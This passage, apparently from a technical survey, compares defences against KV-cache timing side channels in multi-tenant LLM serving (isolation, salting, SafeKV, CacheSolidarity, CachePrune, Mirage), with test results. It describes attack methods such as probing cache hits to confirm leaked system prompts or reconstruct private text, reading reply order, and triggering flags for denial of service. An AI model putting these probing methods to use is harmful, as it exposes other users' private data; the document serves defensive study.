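Researchers who propose other defences usually compare them with full isolation, in which each user has a separate namespace. Pennas and colleagues built five workloads from ShareGPT prompts, each with ten users sending 100 requests, and varied how much of the overlap was within users rather than between them. Yan and Zhang simulated 500 users sending public prompts, and also had 64 tenants share one prefix. Chu and colleagues tested larger models. The table compares isolation with free sharing in each case.

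| Test | Setting | Effect of full isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Pennas and colleagues | 13B model, overlap only within users | almost none |
| Pennas and colleagues | 13B model, overlap only between users | hit rate falls to zero |
| Chu and colleagues | Llama 2, 13B | TTFT 2.3–8.9% higher |
| Chu and colleagues | Llama 2, 70B | TTFT 8.3–38.9% higher |
| Chu and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, multi-turn chat | TTFT 50% higher |
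| Chu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, multi-turn chat | TTFT 118% higher |
| Yan and Zhang | 14B model, 1 request per second | median TTFT 44–46% higher |
| Yan and Zhang | 8B model, 64 tenants, 8 requests per second | TTFT 88 ms instead of 86 ms |
| Yan and Zhang | 8B model, 64 tenants, 16 requests per second | TTFT 1,858 ms instead of 542 ms |

The first two rows match the formula's predictions. Isolation prevented all reuse in the workload where users never repeated themselves, but did not reduce it in the one where only the user's own prompts overlapped. Larger models generally lost more because they take longer to compute each token.

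Chu and colleagues took the conversations for both multi-turn tests from ShareGPT, where they had counted more than three times as much reuse across users as within them. This helps explain why separating users lost so much in those tests, even though a conversation mostly reuses its own history. A chat service whose users have long conversations of their own should lose much less.

Load explains most of the difference between Yan and Zhang's results. The server running the 14B model could handle about one request per second and processed requests one at a time, so recomputing a prefix for one user also delayed everyone waiting. The 8B model had spare capacity at 8 requests per second and hardly slowed down. In a separate throughput test of that model, isolated serving reached its limit at about 14 requests per second, which fits the long delays at 16. At 24 requests per second, the server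 handled about 1.6 times as many requests when tenants could share a prefix, so hp/w in the throughput formula was about 0.6.

A 45% longer wait for the first token adds much less than 45% to the time to a complete answer. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform and found that the time to first token was usually only a fraction of the total time. Cache hits shortened the wait for the first token mainly for long prompts. For short ones, even a nearly complete hit made little difference.

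An operator can therefore estimate the effect on performance before turning on isolation. It mainly needs to know the share of cached tokens that came from another tenant's request, the length of the shared prefixes, and how close the servers are to capacity at peak times.

### Adding the salt where private text begins

Root salting, which puts the salt in the first block, also separates text that every tenant has in common. Addagada proposes boundary salting, which leaves the common blocks unsalted and adds tenant p's salt, σ_p, at block k, the first one that may contain private text:

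h_j = H(h_{j-1}, tokens of block j), for 1 ≤ j < k

h_k = H(σ_p, h_{k-1}, tokens of block k)

h_j = H(h_{j-1}, tokens of block j), for j > k

Block 0 has an unsalted hash. From block k onwards, the hash chain carries the salt, so tenants can't match each other's private text.

In the earlier example with a 40-token preamble, k is 2, because block 2 contains the last eight preamble tokens and the first eight private ones. Tenant B hits blocks 0 and 1 and reuses 32 tokens, just as it would with no salts. But block 2 misses even if B guesses A's eight private tokens correctly.

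#### The 93% estimate

Addagada estimates the saving for a 2,000-token shared preamble followed by a 119-token private tail. The preamble fills 125 blocks, and the engine has to compute only the tail:

1. Computing all 2,119 tokens took 149.6 ms, and reusing all of them took 32.8 ms, so full reuse saves 116.8 ms.
2. The tail's proportional share of the uncached time is 149.6 × 119/2,119 = 8.4 ms.
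3. Adding this to the cached time gives 32.8 + 8.4 = 41.2 ms.
4. The saving is then 149.6 − 41.2 = 108.4 ms, or 92.8% of the full 116.8 ms.

With a 1,500-token preamble and the same total length, the estimate is 62.6%. Addagada extrapolated both figures from the A100 timings and did not measure boundary salting itself.

The method is slightly pessimistic, because the 149.6 ms already includes overhead that step 3 counts again in the 32.8 ms. Dividing the saving evenly among the tokens instead gives 94% and 71%. More importantly, the comparison is with a fully cached prompt, which free sharing would not achieve either if the private tail is new. Compared with free sharing, boundary salting should lose almost nothing except the matches that leak, which are those between different tenants' private text.

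Chu and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of sharing only common prefixes when they tested a baseline that shares a fixed system prompt and isolates everything after it. With a system prompt of about 8,192 tokens, the baseline had a slightly shorter time to first token (TTFT) than SafeKV, which had to classify the text first.

Operators can't just turn on boundary salting, because vLLM always applies cache_salt to the first block and has no setting to apply it to a later one. The per-message salts that dr75 favoured for the long term would have much the same effect as boundary salting.

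#### Choosing the boundary

The service has to fix k before looking anything up. An engine that compared B's prompt with the cache and salted the first block that differed would undo the protection. If B correctly guessed A's private text, the guess would match the cached text, so the engine would add the salt only after it and B would get a hit.

The operator also has to round the boundary down to the start of a block. Rounding the 40-token preamble up to three blocks would leave block 2 unsalted, and B could then confirm a guess at the eight private tokens in it.

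Addagada suggests choosing k from a sharing policy or from a scan for personal data. A fixed application template is safer than a scan, which may miss some of that data. Either way, the component that builds the prompt has to pass the engine the position where the private part starts.

### What other tenants can still probe

Addagada argues that salting a common preamble protects nothing. If all tenants' requests start with the same text, they all hit the same blocks, so an attacker can't use those hits to work out which tenant sent what. This is true among users of one application that adds the preamble itself, because the attacker's own requests also start with it, so a hit on it gives the attacker no new information.

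The argument fails when outsiders can use the same cache. On a service where customers write their own prompts, an attacker can still send a supposedly leaked copy of a company's system prompt and confirm from a cache hit that it is genuine. In the same paper, Addagada calls recovering shared preambles prompt theft, because the preambles often contain company policies and tool definitions.

Preambles that vary between requests are also a problem. An application might place a retrieved document right after its fixed instructions. If the operator treats that document as common text, a cache hit reveals that someone has been asking about it. Sun and Xiao exploited this to identify the right passage out of four. With coding assistants, the long shared prefix is often the contents of a private repository.

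The shared part should therefore contain only text that every possible attacker may know and whose recent use is not sensitive. Popularity is a poor test of this, but it helps operators find prefixes worth reviewing. Counting requests can make one busy user's private prefix look common. Chen and colleagues found that counting the different sessions that read a block picked out shared text 4 to 700 times more selectively than counting requests.

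An operator with a confidential preamble could use two salts, one for the application in block 0 and one for the tenant at block k. Requests from outsiders would then miss the cache from the first block, while the application's users would still share the preamble. This needs the same engine change as boundary salting.

### Group salts and prompt layout

Group salts, where everyone in a company, department or project gets the same salt, already work on current engines. Suppose the thousand customers in the example are employees of 50 companies, and each company has its own salt. The cache then holds 50 copies of the system prompt instead of a thousand, which takes about 5.5 GB instead of 109 GB, and only the first employee in each company to send a request waits the extra 110 ms.

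But colleagues can probe each other's private text, which boundary salting would prevent. Many commercial services accept this risk. According to Pennas and colleagues, Amazon Bedrock separates caches by account and Google's Vertex AI by project, boundaries similar to those OpenAI and Azure use. Judging by the Alibaba logs, such boundaries probably preserve most cache reuse.

Applications can also control sharing by how they order the text in their prompts. Suppose a 2,119-token prompt has a customer's name after 1,500 tokens, followed by 500 more tokens of standard instructions. The name prevents customers from sharing those 500 tokens. Moving the name after the instructions extends the common part to 2,000 tokens and, by Addagada's estimate, raises the retained benefit from 62.6% to 92.8%.

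An application can imitate boundary salting without changing the engine by putting a long random identifier for the user between the common instructions and the private text. Everything after the identifier is then cached separately for each user.

The application must insert the identifier itself and keep users from writing that part of the prompt. Pennas and colleagues implemented their isolation baseline with a single identifying token at the start, which is enough for measuring lost reuse. It would be a weak defence against an attacker who can send complete prompts, because a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows at most 152,000 identifiers. A longer identifier solves this on vLLM if it fills at least one whole block. On SGLang, such an attacker could still work out the identifier one token at a time, so the layout is safe there only if the application builds the whole prompt.

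## Sharing some prefixes and isolating others

Boundary salts and group salts require someone to decide in advance which text tenants may share. Two research systems decide this while the service is running. SafeKV scans the text and shares whatever looks harmless, while CacheSolidarity tracks who reuses the text, regardless of its content. Both recover much of the speed of a shared prefix cache, but each leaves some private text open to probing.

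### How SafeKV decides what to share

Chu and colleagues built SafeKV on SGLang. It adds two fields to each node of the radix tree, one for the tenant who created the node and one for a tag that marks it as private or shareable. Every new node starts as private. During a lookup, the engine checks the tag at each step down the tree and stops at the first private node that belongs to another tenant.

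A background process then examines the text in up to three stages:

1. Rules search for fixed patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and ID numbers, and for keywords that the operator has listed.
2. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, reads whatever the rules did not catch.
3. If the small model is unsure, the model that serves the customers checks the text again, together with recent turns of the conversation.

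A block becomes shareable only after it passes these checks. Until then, only its creator can use it, so a slow detector reduces reuse but not privacy.

Chu and colleagues first tried models trained specifically to find personal data. One of them, Piiranha, has a reported accuracy of 99.4%, but it detected only 33.4% of the personal data in a test with 16 types that were new to it. General-purpose language models handled unfamiliar formats better.

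The paper estimates the risk of sharing a private block by multiplying the miss rates of the three stages:

P(leak) = α₁ × α₂ × α₃

Each rate counts only the blocks that the previous stages missed. If the rules missed 60% of private blocks, the small model 5% of those and the large model 10% of the remainder, 0.3% of private blocks would leak. But the large model only checks blocks that the small model classified with low confidence. If the small model classified all the blocks it missed with high confidence, the large model would check none of them and 3% would leak.

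#### Watching for suspicious access

Detectors make mistakes, so SafeKV also monitors shareable blocks and can make them private again. For each block, it computes a reuse diversity ratio over a short time window:

RDR = number of different tenants that hit the block / total number of hits

The paper describes the trigger in two opposite ways. The design section treats a high ratio as suspicious if one tenant was almost the only previous user of the block, but the security analysis and the experiment treat a low ratio as suspicious, because repeated probing adds hits faster than it adds tenants.

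Suppose a victim hits a block once and an attacker hits it 19 times from one account. The ratio is 2/20, or 0.1, which would trigger the low-ratio rule. If the attacker uses 19 accounts instead, the ratio is 20/20, and only the high-ratio rule could catch the attack. Chu and colleagues assume that attackers can open any number of accounts, so a deployment would probably need both rules. Neither rule stops an attacker who needs only one hit. Sun and Xiao raise this objection to all defences that react to probing, because the attacker already has the answer when the defence reacts.

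### How SafeKV performed in its authors' tests

Chu and colleagues tested SafeKV on a server with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs and six models, including Phi-4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1. The private text came from a multilingual dataset with 54 categories of personal data. Simulated attackers sent guesses at private prefixes and compared the times to first token (TTFTs).

The defence success rate averaged above 94%, and with DeepSeek-R1 it was between 96.24% and 96.90%. This is the share of probing windows in which the attacker could not reliably tell hits on sensitive text from misses. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) points out that such figures do not show how an attacker's reliability changes with server load. A busy server blurs the timing even without a defence, which can make any defence look better.

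The detector's accuracy depended on the kind of text. The rules alone reached 37% to 39% in four languages, although the paper says elsewhere that they catch 60% to 70% of private blocks in production. The small model reached about 97% on ordinary personal data but only about 50% on longer prompts where the context made the text sensitive. On those prompts, adding DeepSeek-R1 as the third stage raised accuracy above 90%, though a service that runs a weaker model would have a less accurate third stage.

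In a separate test of the monitor, Chu and colleagues had attackers probe the same prefix repeatedly and computed the AUC in five-second windows. The AUC stayed high without the monitor. With it, the attacker could still read the signal until the ratio dropped below the threshold, after which the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

SafeKV's performance gains were largest in multi-turn chat. Full isolation raised TTFT by 50% for Qwen3-235B and 118% for DeepSeek-R1, while SafeKV raised it by 12% and 34%. At 16 requests per second, SafeKV processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as full isolation. Short, unrelated private queries had little to share, so all the methods had similar TTFTs.

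The rules took about 0.1 ms per prompt on average, and the small model took 113 to 125 ms. Fewer than 8% of requests reached the large model. Detection did not directly delay requests, but it does need GPU time.

### Sharing text that comes after a secret

A private block in a prefix cache also prevents other tenants from reusing anything after it. Suppose a prompt contains 300 tokens of instructions, a patient's name and then 6,000 tokens of a public medical guideline. The guideline's tensors depend on the name, so a cache hit on them would confirm the name.

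*CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to share the guideline as well. The system splits each prompt at the sensitive tokens and stores stretches of at least 128 tokens from the text between them. A later prompt can reuse a stretch at any position. The stored tensors come from a different context, so the engine recomputes them for the 25% of tokens that depend most on text outside the stretch.

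Unlike ordinary prefix caching, this can change the model's output. Answer quality fell from 0.30 to 0.28 on one question-answering dataset and from 0.25 to 0.23 on another, but did not change on meeting summaries.

A simulated attacker with unlimited probes could not directly recover any of the tokens that the detector had marked, because the design prevents other users from getting cache hits on them. The attacker could still infer some from the surrounding text, on average 2.2% exactly and 6.4% in meaning. When Wu and colleagues deliberately made the detector miss up to 20% of sensitive tokens, direct recovery increased. Marking too many tokens made inference from context harder, so a detector that errs towards marking more tokens is safer.

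CachePrune reduced time to first token by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a baseline that reused nothing between requests, even those from the same user. The test filled the cache beforehand with a copy of each prompt in which only the sensitive words differed, so the speedup is close to a best case.

In its strictest setting, CachePrune treats everything the user typed as private and shares only system prompts and retrieved documents. Even then, a cache hit on a document reveals something about the question that retrieved it, as Sun and Xiao showed with four Wikipedia passages.

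### How CacheSolidarity limits repeated guesses

Reconstructing a prompt takes many guesses that all start with the same text. CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, therefore stops reuse at the point where different users' prompts have already diverged. It runs on vLLM and adds two fields to each block: an owner, which is the user whose request created the block, and a flag, which is initially off.

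| Lookup | What the engine does |
|---|---|
| Miss | computes the block and records the user as its owner |
| Hit on the user's own unflagged block | reuses it |
| Hit on another user's unflagged block | reuses it and sets the flag |
| Hit on a flagged block | reuses it, but continues only if the next block belongs to the user |

In the paper's example, three users send prompts that begin with the same text, which fills blocks 1 and 2, and continue with different private details. The engine sets the flag only on the last block of a match:

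1. User 1 sends the first prompt. The engine creates blocks 1 and 2, then more blocks for User 1's details.
2. User 2 hits blocks 1 and 2. The engine flags block 2 and creates blocks 6, 7 and 8 for User 2's details.
3. User 1 sends a follow-up. The block after the flag belongs to User 1, so reuse continues.
4. User 3 sends the same opening with other details. Reuse stops at block 2, and the engine computes the rest.

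Reuse would also have stopped at block 2 if User 3 had guessed User 1's details correctly, so right and wrong guesses look the same.

If User 2 had never sent a prompt, User 3 could have made one guess before the flag was set. A wrong guess would have matched blocks 1 and 2 and set the flag, blocking further guesses, even from other accounts. A correct guess would have hit User 1's private blocks.

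The checks themselves are cheap. They add an average of 0.007 ms per request and 32 bytes per block.

### Turning protection off when timing is unreadable

High load can hide the difference in TTFT between a cache hit and a miss. CacheSolidarity's Activator component stops enforcing the flags when this happens, so that users can share more of the cache.

Before deployment, the operator measures how much the distributions of hit times and miss times overlap at different request rates and prompt lengths. While the service is running, the Activator uses the recent request rate and average prompt length to look up the overlap. If the overlap is above a fixed threshold, users can reuse blocks beyond a flag. Otherwise, or if the operator hasn't measured that combination, protection stays on. The engine keeps recording owners and flags in either case.

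In a ten-minute test with Llama 2 13B on an A100, attacks stopped succeeding at thresholds above about 60%. Pennas and colleagues recommend thresholds of 80% to 100% for medical, legal and other confidential uses, 50% to 70% for general uses, and 20% to 40% where speed matters most.

The lower settings rely on the attacker timing only the probing request. Sun and Xiao showed that the requests queued behind it can reveal a cache hit even when its own TTFT does not, and the Activator could turn protection off in those conditions. The Activator also does not account for cached-token counts, which stay readable at any load. A threshold of 100% avoids both problems by keeping protection on all the time.

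An attacker might also try to switch protection off by sending a burst of requests. Pennas and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the Activator averages over a time window and all users, and because existing flags stay in place while protection is off. They keep the threshold fixed so that an attacker cannot gradually shift it.

These arguments are plausible, but the authors did not test them against an attacker who tries to control the Activator. On a server that normally handles ten requests per second, a few accounts could change the total considerably. They could also lower the average prompt length by sending many short requests, which would make the Activator look up a high overlap even if the probe is long. The surviving flags limit later attacks but don't protect anything while the Activator ignores them.

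### What the security theorem covers

Pennas and colleagues express CacheSolidarity's security as non-interference, meaning that an attacker's observations do not depend on the secret. Their theorem compares two cache states that differ only in the contents of blocks the attacker does not own. The attacker's request produces the same hits and misses in both states if it hits neither the first block nor any unflagged block in either state.

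The paper describes two cases that the theorem doesn't cover. A secret in the first block is unprotected because there is no earlier block to carry a flag. A secret is also unprotected against a correct first guess, because the engine sets the flag only after a hit.

As written, however, the conditions exclude far more. A prefix cache ends its lookup at the first miss, so a request that misses the first block misses all the others. The theorem therefore covers only requests that hit no blocks, and those would look the same on an unprotected cache. It does not cover User 3 in the example, who hits block 1. The protection against User 3 comes from the lookup rule, which ends reuse at the flag regardless of what User 1 wrote next.

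The two cache states also have the same flags, so the theorem does not cover what an attacker might learn from the flags themselves. Sun and Xiao found a real leak here when they tested the public code on an L40S GPU with protection always on. The victim's text affects where a flag ends up, and the flag's position affects how much of a later request hits. From the size of that hit, they could tell with an advantage of 0.973 to 0.981 whether the victim had sent a given text. The advantage was at most 0.1 in the same measurements with CacheSolidarity switched off, so the defence had created a new leak. They could also read the first hit on another user's text, with an advantage of 0.979 to 0.983.

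### How often the two exceptions occur

Pennas and colleagues estimated how often each case occurs in four public prompt datasets. They used software to find personal data, and they used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to guess it.

| Dataset | Secret in the first block | Correct first guess |
|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 0.01% of prompts | 5.03% of prompts |
| OASST1 | 1.08% | 3.8% |
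| ShareGPT | 1.35% | 2.63% |
| Flan | 0.12% | 1.51% |

The averages are 0.64% and 3.24%. A current model would probably guess better than BERT.

These rates apply only to attackers who have to guess. An attacker checking whether a particular account number or leaked document is in the cache already has the text, so if it is cached, the first guess is correct. That guess will succeed unless another user has already caused a flag earlier in the prompt. CacheSolidarity is therefore much better at preventing reconstruction, which takes many guesses, than at preventing an attacker from confirming a single value.

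### Comparing CacheSolidarity with isolation and SafeKV

Pennas and colleagues ran their five ShareGPT workloads at ten requests per second, with one of the ten users acting as an attacker. CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than full isolation. On average across the workloads, it performed within 5% to 10% of free sharing. The remaining gap in cache hits came from isolating safe prefixes.

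In the security comparison, CacheSolidarity protected 96.12% of prompts and SafeKV 96.95%. This difference is not meaningful, because neither figure seems to directly measure attack success. CacheSolidarity's figure exactly equals 100% minus the two average failure rates above, while SafeKV's is the share of prompts in which one of its three stages found the secret. The comparison therefore treats a wrong guess by BERT the same as a detected secret, and it leaves out what attackers can learn from the flags.

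The speed comparison may also understate how fast SafeKV would be in a normal deployment. SafeKV's code is not public, so Pennas and colleagues rebuilt it on vLLM from the paper's description. In every test on a single A100, SafeKV's small language model ran on the same GPU as the served model. With Llama 2 13B, this reduced the memory available for cached tensors from 15.7 to 13.1 GB. The small model took 2.6 seconds per prompt, about 20 times as long as Chu and colleagues had measured. Blocks stayed private while they waited for the small model, and the engine may have evicted some before anyone could share them.

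When Pennas and colleagues served Llama 3 70B and gave the classifier its own GPU, SafeKV was much faster than isolation and came closer to CacheSolidarity's speed. An operator with a spare GPU can therefore expect a smaller difference between SafeKV and CacheSolidarity than in the A100 results.

CacheSolidarity's results may have been affected by a bug. Sun and Xiao found that the public code does not clear a block's flag when the engine reuses the block for other text, so old flags limit sharing of unrelated prefixes. If the published measurements used the same code, a corrected version would share more. The public code also lacks the Activator.

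### Missed secrets or free first guesses

SafeKV fails to isolate private text that does not look private to its detector. Pennas and colleagues give examples such as "I pick up insulin weekly" and "I work in the only bakery in the city". A company's system prompt or unpublished source code may contain no personal data at all, so SafeKV could share it unless the operator has written rules for it. Other tenants can then probe the shared text until the monitor reacts.

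CacheSolidarity protects text on any subject equally well, but it also isolates harmless text. Suppose two applications have system prompts that share their first 16 tokens and then differ. CacheSolidarity flags that opening block the first time a request for one application reuses the block cached for the other. From then on, each new user of either application can reuse only the opening block and has to compute the rest of the system prompt once. Fixed boundaries would let all of an application's users share the whole prompt.

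For a bank mainly protecting account numbers, SafeKV seems the better fit, because simple rules can recognise them and CacheSolidarity would let an attacker confirm a correct first guess. For a service with unpredictable private text, CacheSolidarity at least makes long reconstructions difficult. An operator could also use both, sharing a block only if SafeKV's detector has cleared it and no CacheSolidarity flag prevents sharing. An attacker would then need a secret that the detector missed and would get only one unrestricted guess at it, though the flags would still leak information. If even a small leak is unacceptable, Pennas and colleagues recommend full isolation.

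Sun and Xiao prove a more general limit on selective sharing. Any speed-up that a tenant can notice from other tenants' text also tells the tenant something about that text. Suppose k other accounts have sent a text, and let ε be the greatest advantage an attacker may have in detecting it. For a tenant within the rate limits, the average time saved is then limited by:

time saved ≤ R × k × ε

R is the range within which the tenant's waiting time can vary. If R is 110 ms and ε is 0.01, text that one other account has sent can shorten the tenant's wait by at most 1.1 ms on average. For text that a thousand accounts have sent, the limit is larger than R, so it has no effect.

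Text that many users send is the best candidate for sharing, because each user's contribution can stay well hidden. CacheSolidarity does nearly the reverse. It allows the first hit on another user's text and then becomes stricter. A system could instead share a text only after enough accounts have sent it, but Sun and Xiao note that an attacker could use several accounts to reach the required number.

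### Setting off the flags on purpose

An attacker could use CacheSolidarity's flags to slow down a service. Pennas and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their rules. If a 2,000-token system prompt fills 125 blocks and the attacker can write complete prompts, a request that matches only the first block would flag that block. Every later user who has no copy of the second block would then have to compute the other 1,984 tokens, which takes about 109 ms at the speed Addagada measured on an A100. The flag remains until the engine evicts the first block, which may take a long time because that block is in constant use.

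The service loses at most roughly what it would lose under full isolation, because users can still reuse their own copies afterwards, and the attacker learns nothing from the attack. The attack does not work if the application adds the whole system prompt itself, because every user's request then matches all of it. The attacker in the experiments by Pennas and colleagues varied only the private values at the end of a common template, which does little harm to the sharing of the template.

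SafeKV's monitor has a similar weakness if it reacts to a low ratio of tenants to hits. If five tenants each hit a harmless block once in a window and an attacker hits it 45 times, the ratio falls to 6/50, or 0.12, and the monitor may make the block private. With 500 tenants, the attacker would need about 3,700 hits to do the same, so popular prefixes are harder to disrupt. SafeKV then checks the text again and can restore sharing. Chu and colleagues exclude denial of service from their threat model, but warn that an aggressive threshold can reduce the reuse of popular, harmless prefixes.

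## Hiding the time difference between hits and misses

SafeKV and CacheSolidarity do not hide the timing of the hits they permit. A service could instead let tenants share the whole cache and delay its replies so that hits and misses appear to take the same time. Tenants would lose the faster replies, but the provider would still save GPU time.

### Padding and random delay

The simplest defence pads each hit to the average time of a miss. This fails because miss times vary. If misses take between 100 and 300 ms, with an average of 150 ms, and every hit takes 150 ms, a reply after 250 ms must be a miss. Chu and colleagues point out that some misses are very slow, so a service may have to pad hits to near the slow end of the range. When Yan and Zhang padded every reply to a sensitive prompt on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median time to first token (TTFT) rose from 149 ms to 417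 ms.

Adding a random delay to each reply makes a single timing unreliable, but an attacker can average several. Let g be the gap between hits and misses and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If the attacker averages n independent timings and picks the closer of the two expected values, the chance of error is:

error = Φ(−g√n / 2σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When the noise is as large as the gap, the error falls as follows.

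| Independent probes | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 9 | 6.7% |
| 16 | 2.3% |
| 22 | 1% |

Doubling the noise raises the number of probes needed for a 1% error from 22 to 87, but the noise also delays honest users. An exponentially distributed delay, for example, has a mean equal to its standard deviation, so if that standard deviation equals the gap between hit and miss times, the delay cancels out the average time saved by a hit.

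However, independent probes are hard to get because an attacker's own probe enters the cache. If the attacker sends the same guess again, it hits whether or not the victim sent that text. Yan and Zhang tested an attacker who repeated guesses and measured an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. When they removed the effect of the attacker's own entries, the AUC rose to 0.975. To average 22 timings of one guess, an attacker would repeatedly need the entry to leave the cache and the victim to send the text again.

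An attacker can get around this by timing requests queued behind the probe, since a single hit moves all of them forward. Sun and Xiao added exponentially distributed delays to timings recorded on an idle engine. To cut the attacker's advantage to 0.1, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times as long as the shift in the queue, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply. With the 20 ms of noise that Addagada simulated, the advantage stayed above 0.98 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more. Rounding reply times up to fixed intervals doesn't solve this either, because a small shift can still move a reply into an earlier interval.

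### Larger blocks

Larger blocks make free text even harder to reconstruct. Going from 16 to 32 unknown tokens raises the number of possible blocks from about 10^83 to about 10^166. The added delay is small when prompts are long. On average, a request loses half a block of reuse where it diverges from a cached one. For 128-token blocks, that is about 64 tokens, or 3.5 ms at the speed Addagada measured on an A100.

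But block size does little to protect a field in a known template. Suppose an account number takes up four tokens of a 16-token block and the template supplies the other twelve. The attacker copies those twelve and can test each guess at the account number with a single request. In a 64-token block, the attacker would copy 60 tokens instead. A larger block helps only if it also includes text the attacker doesn't know, such as a customer's question right after the account number.

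OpenAI's newer models, starting with GPT-5.6, match even more coarsely. By default, they save a prefix only up to the end of a message, so a probe has to match the whole message. An attacker therefore can't guess a long message word by word, but if the message is a form letter in which only the name changes, the attacker can still test each possible name with one probe.

### Rate limits and streaming

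Rate limits slow reconstruction. Chu and colleagues estimate that EarlyBird needs about 113 requests per token, so at 60 requests per minute a 12-token phrase would take about 23 minutes, by which time the entry may have expired. No usable rate limit prevents an attacker from confirming a single value, because that takes only one request.

Reading the queue takes more requests, but not many. Sun and Xiao used 20 to 176 requests per reading on a busy engine and four on an idle one. The requests have to arrive in a short burst, so a provider could enforce its rate limits per second. For a 1,024-token text, an attacker would then need an account with a limit of about 3,000 requests per minute, or several accounts with lower limits. Blocking such bursts would also affect honest customers who send batches of documents for one-word classification.

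With streaming off, clients receive only the complete answer, but an attacker can request a one-token answer, which arrives as soon as prefill ends. A minimum answer length would add some decoding time to every measurement. Fahey (2026) notes in *CacheProbe* that the relay OpenRouter does not allow one-token answers from some models, which makes TTFT harder to measure precisely.

### How Mirage detects guessing

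Mirage, Yan and Zhang's system, pads replies only when someone appears to be guessing. An attacker reconstructing a prompt has to try many continuations of the same opening text. Mirage keeps a score for each sensitive prefix and updates it with every request:

new score = γ^Δt × old score + ω × φ

Δt is the number of seconds since the previous request, γ is 0.995 by default, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1 for how sensitive the prefix is. φ is 1 if the continuation, meaning everything after the prefix, is new to Mirage, and 0 if it is not. A guess therefore counts as new even if the attacker puts it in the middle of a template. Right and wrong guesses count equally, and exact repeats add nothing by default.

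The score determines how Mirage treats the reply.

| Phase | Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the prefix is public (ω = 0) | no delay |
| 1 | the prefix is sensitive and the score is at or below the threshold | no delay |
| 2 | the score is above the threshold | every reply under the prefix looks like a miss |

With the default threshold of 1 and a weight of 1, the first new continuation raises the score to exactly 1 and gets a fast reply. If another follows ten seconds later, the score becomes 0.951 + 1 = 1.951, and Mirage starts padding. The score then takes about 133 seconds without requests to fall back to 1. Mirage caps the score so that one flood of requests can't keep replies for a prefix padded indefinitely. It keeps scores outside the GPU cache, so an attacker can't reset them by pushing out old entries.

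#### How many probes an attacker needs

Yan and Zhang justify the counting with a lower bound from information theory. If a secret has M possible values and an uncertainty of H bits, and each probe reveals at most C bits, an attacker who wants to be wrong with a probability of at most ε needs at least this many probes:

k ≥ (H − h₂(ε) − ε × log₂(M − 1)) / C

The two subtracted terms allow for errors and vanish as ε approaches zero. h₂(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability ε. A random eight-digit account number has log₂(10^8) = 26.6 bits of uncertainty. If a probe reveals only a hit or a miss, C is at most 1, so the attacker needs at least 27 probes.

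This bound is far too low for an account number. An attacker could reach it only if each probe ruled out half the remaining numbers, but a cache probe tests just one number, so the search could take up to 10^8 probes. When the cache matches single tokens, an unpadded reply can also reveal how much of a prompt matched, which raises C. For a secret with only two possible values, H is 1 bit and the bound allows an attacker to succeed with a single probe.

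### Imitating a miss

To pad a reply convincingly, Mirage has to know how long a miss would take under the current load. It fits a straight line to recent requests that found nothing in the cache:

miss time ≈ a + bL

Mirage estimates the time for a typical miss as a + bL, where L is the prompt length in tokens, a is the fixed overhead and b is the time per token. To set its target, it adds the 97th percentile of recent deviations from this estimate, raises the total by 20% as a safety margin, and adds up to 10 ms of random jitter. For example, if a is 30 ms, b is 0.06 ms and the prompt has 2,000 tokens, a typical miss takes 150 ms. If the 97th percentile is 25 ms above that, the target is (150 + 25) × 1.2 = 210 ms plus jitter.

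Under a locked prefix, any reply ready before the target time waits until then, whether it hit or missed. Only the slowest misses, about 3%, arrive later. Yan and Zhang also tried padding each hit to a randomly chosen recent miss time. That cut the average padding from 35 to 10 ms, but a classifier separated hits from misses with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.53 for the common target. This happened because the misses in an attack were slower than typical recent ones, so some padded hits came back too early.

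Delaying only the first token would create another signal. If a hit produces its first token after 35 ms and another every 20 ms, holding the first until 210 ms would make it arrive together with the next eight. Mirage therefore delays every token by 175 ms, which preserves the gaps between them. The gateway adds the delay, so the GPU still reuses the shared tensors and moves on to other requests at full speed.

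PromptPeek uses the order in which replies arrive on SGLang. To hide this order, the gateway groups replies under a locked prefix when they are ready at about the same time, then sends the replies in each group in random order.

### How Mirage performed

Yan and Zhang added Mirage to SGLang and ran it on NVIDIA A40 GPUs with Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 1.8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They tested it on 500 fictitious medical consultations built from public lists of names, medical questions and system prompts. To make the attack easier, they had the server match cached text one token at a time and handle one request at a time.

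The EarlyBird attack targeted one token among 467 candidates, and InputSnatch targeted a patient's name and condition among 250,000 combinations. OptiLeak, an attack related to PromptPeek, targeted individual sensitive tokens by observing the order of replies. The table shows the success rates after up to 10,000 guesses, without a defence and with Mirage.

| Attack | DeepSeek 14B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 1.8B |
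|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird | 92.4% → 0.2% | 33.4% → 0% | 6.2% → 0% |
| InputSnatch | 59.4% → 0.4% | 34.2% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% |
| OptiLeak | 68.8% → 0% | 81.8% → 0% | 67.6% → 0% |

Mirage did about as well against these attacks as separate namespaces, which reduced them to between 0% and 1%. All three attacks need many guesses, which is what Mirage detects. The table has no results for an attacker who wants to confirm one value.

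On public prompts, the median TTFT was 55.2 ms with Mirage and 54.4 ms without it. At 24 requests per second, the Llama server with Mirage matched the throughput of an unprotected one, keeping the full 1.6-fold advantage over isolation. In the earlier test of 64 tenants at 16 requests per second, TTFT with Mirage was 611 ms, close to the 542 ms of free sharing and about a third of the TTFT with isolation. Checking and updating a score took about 6.4 microseconds.

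#### An attacker who knows the design

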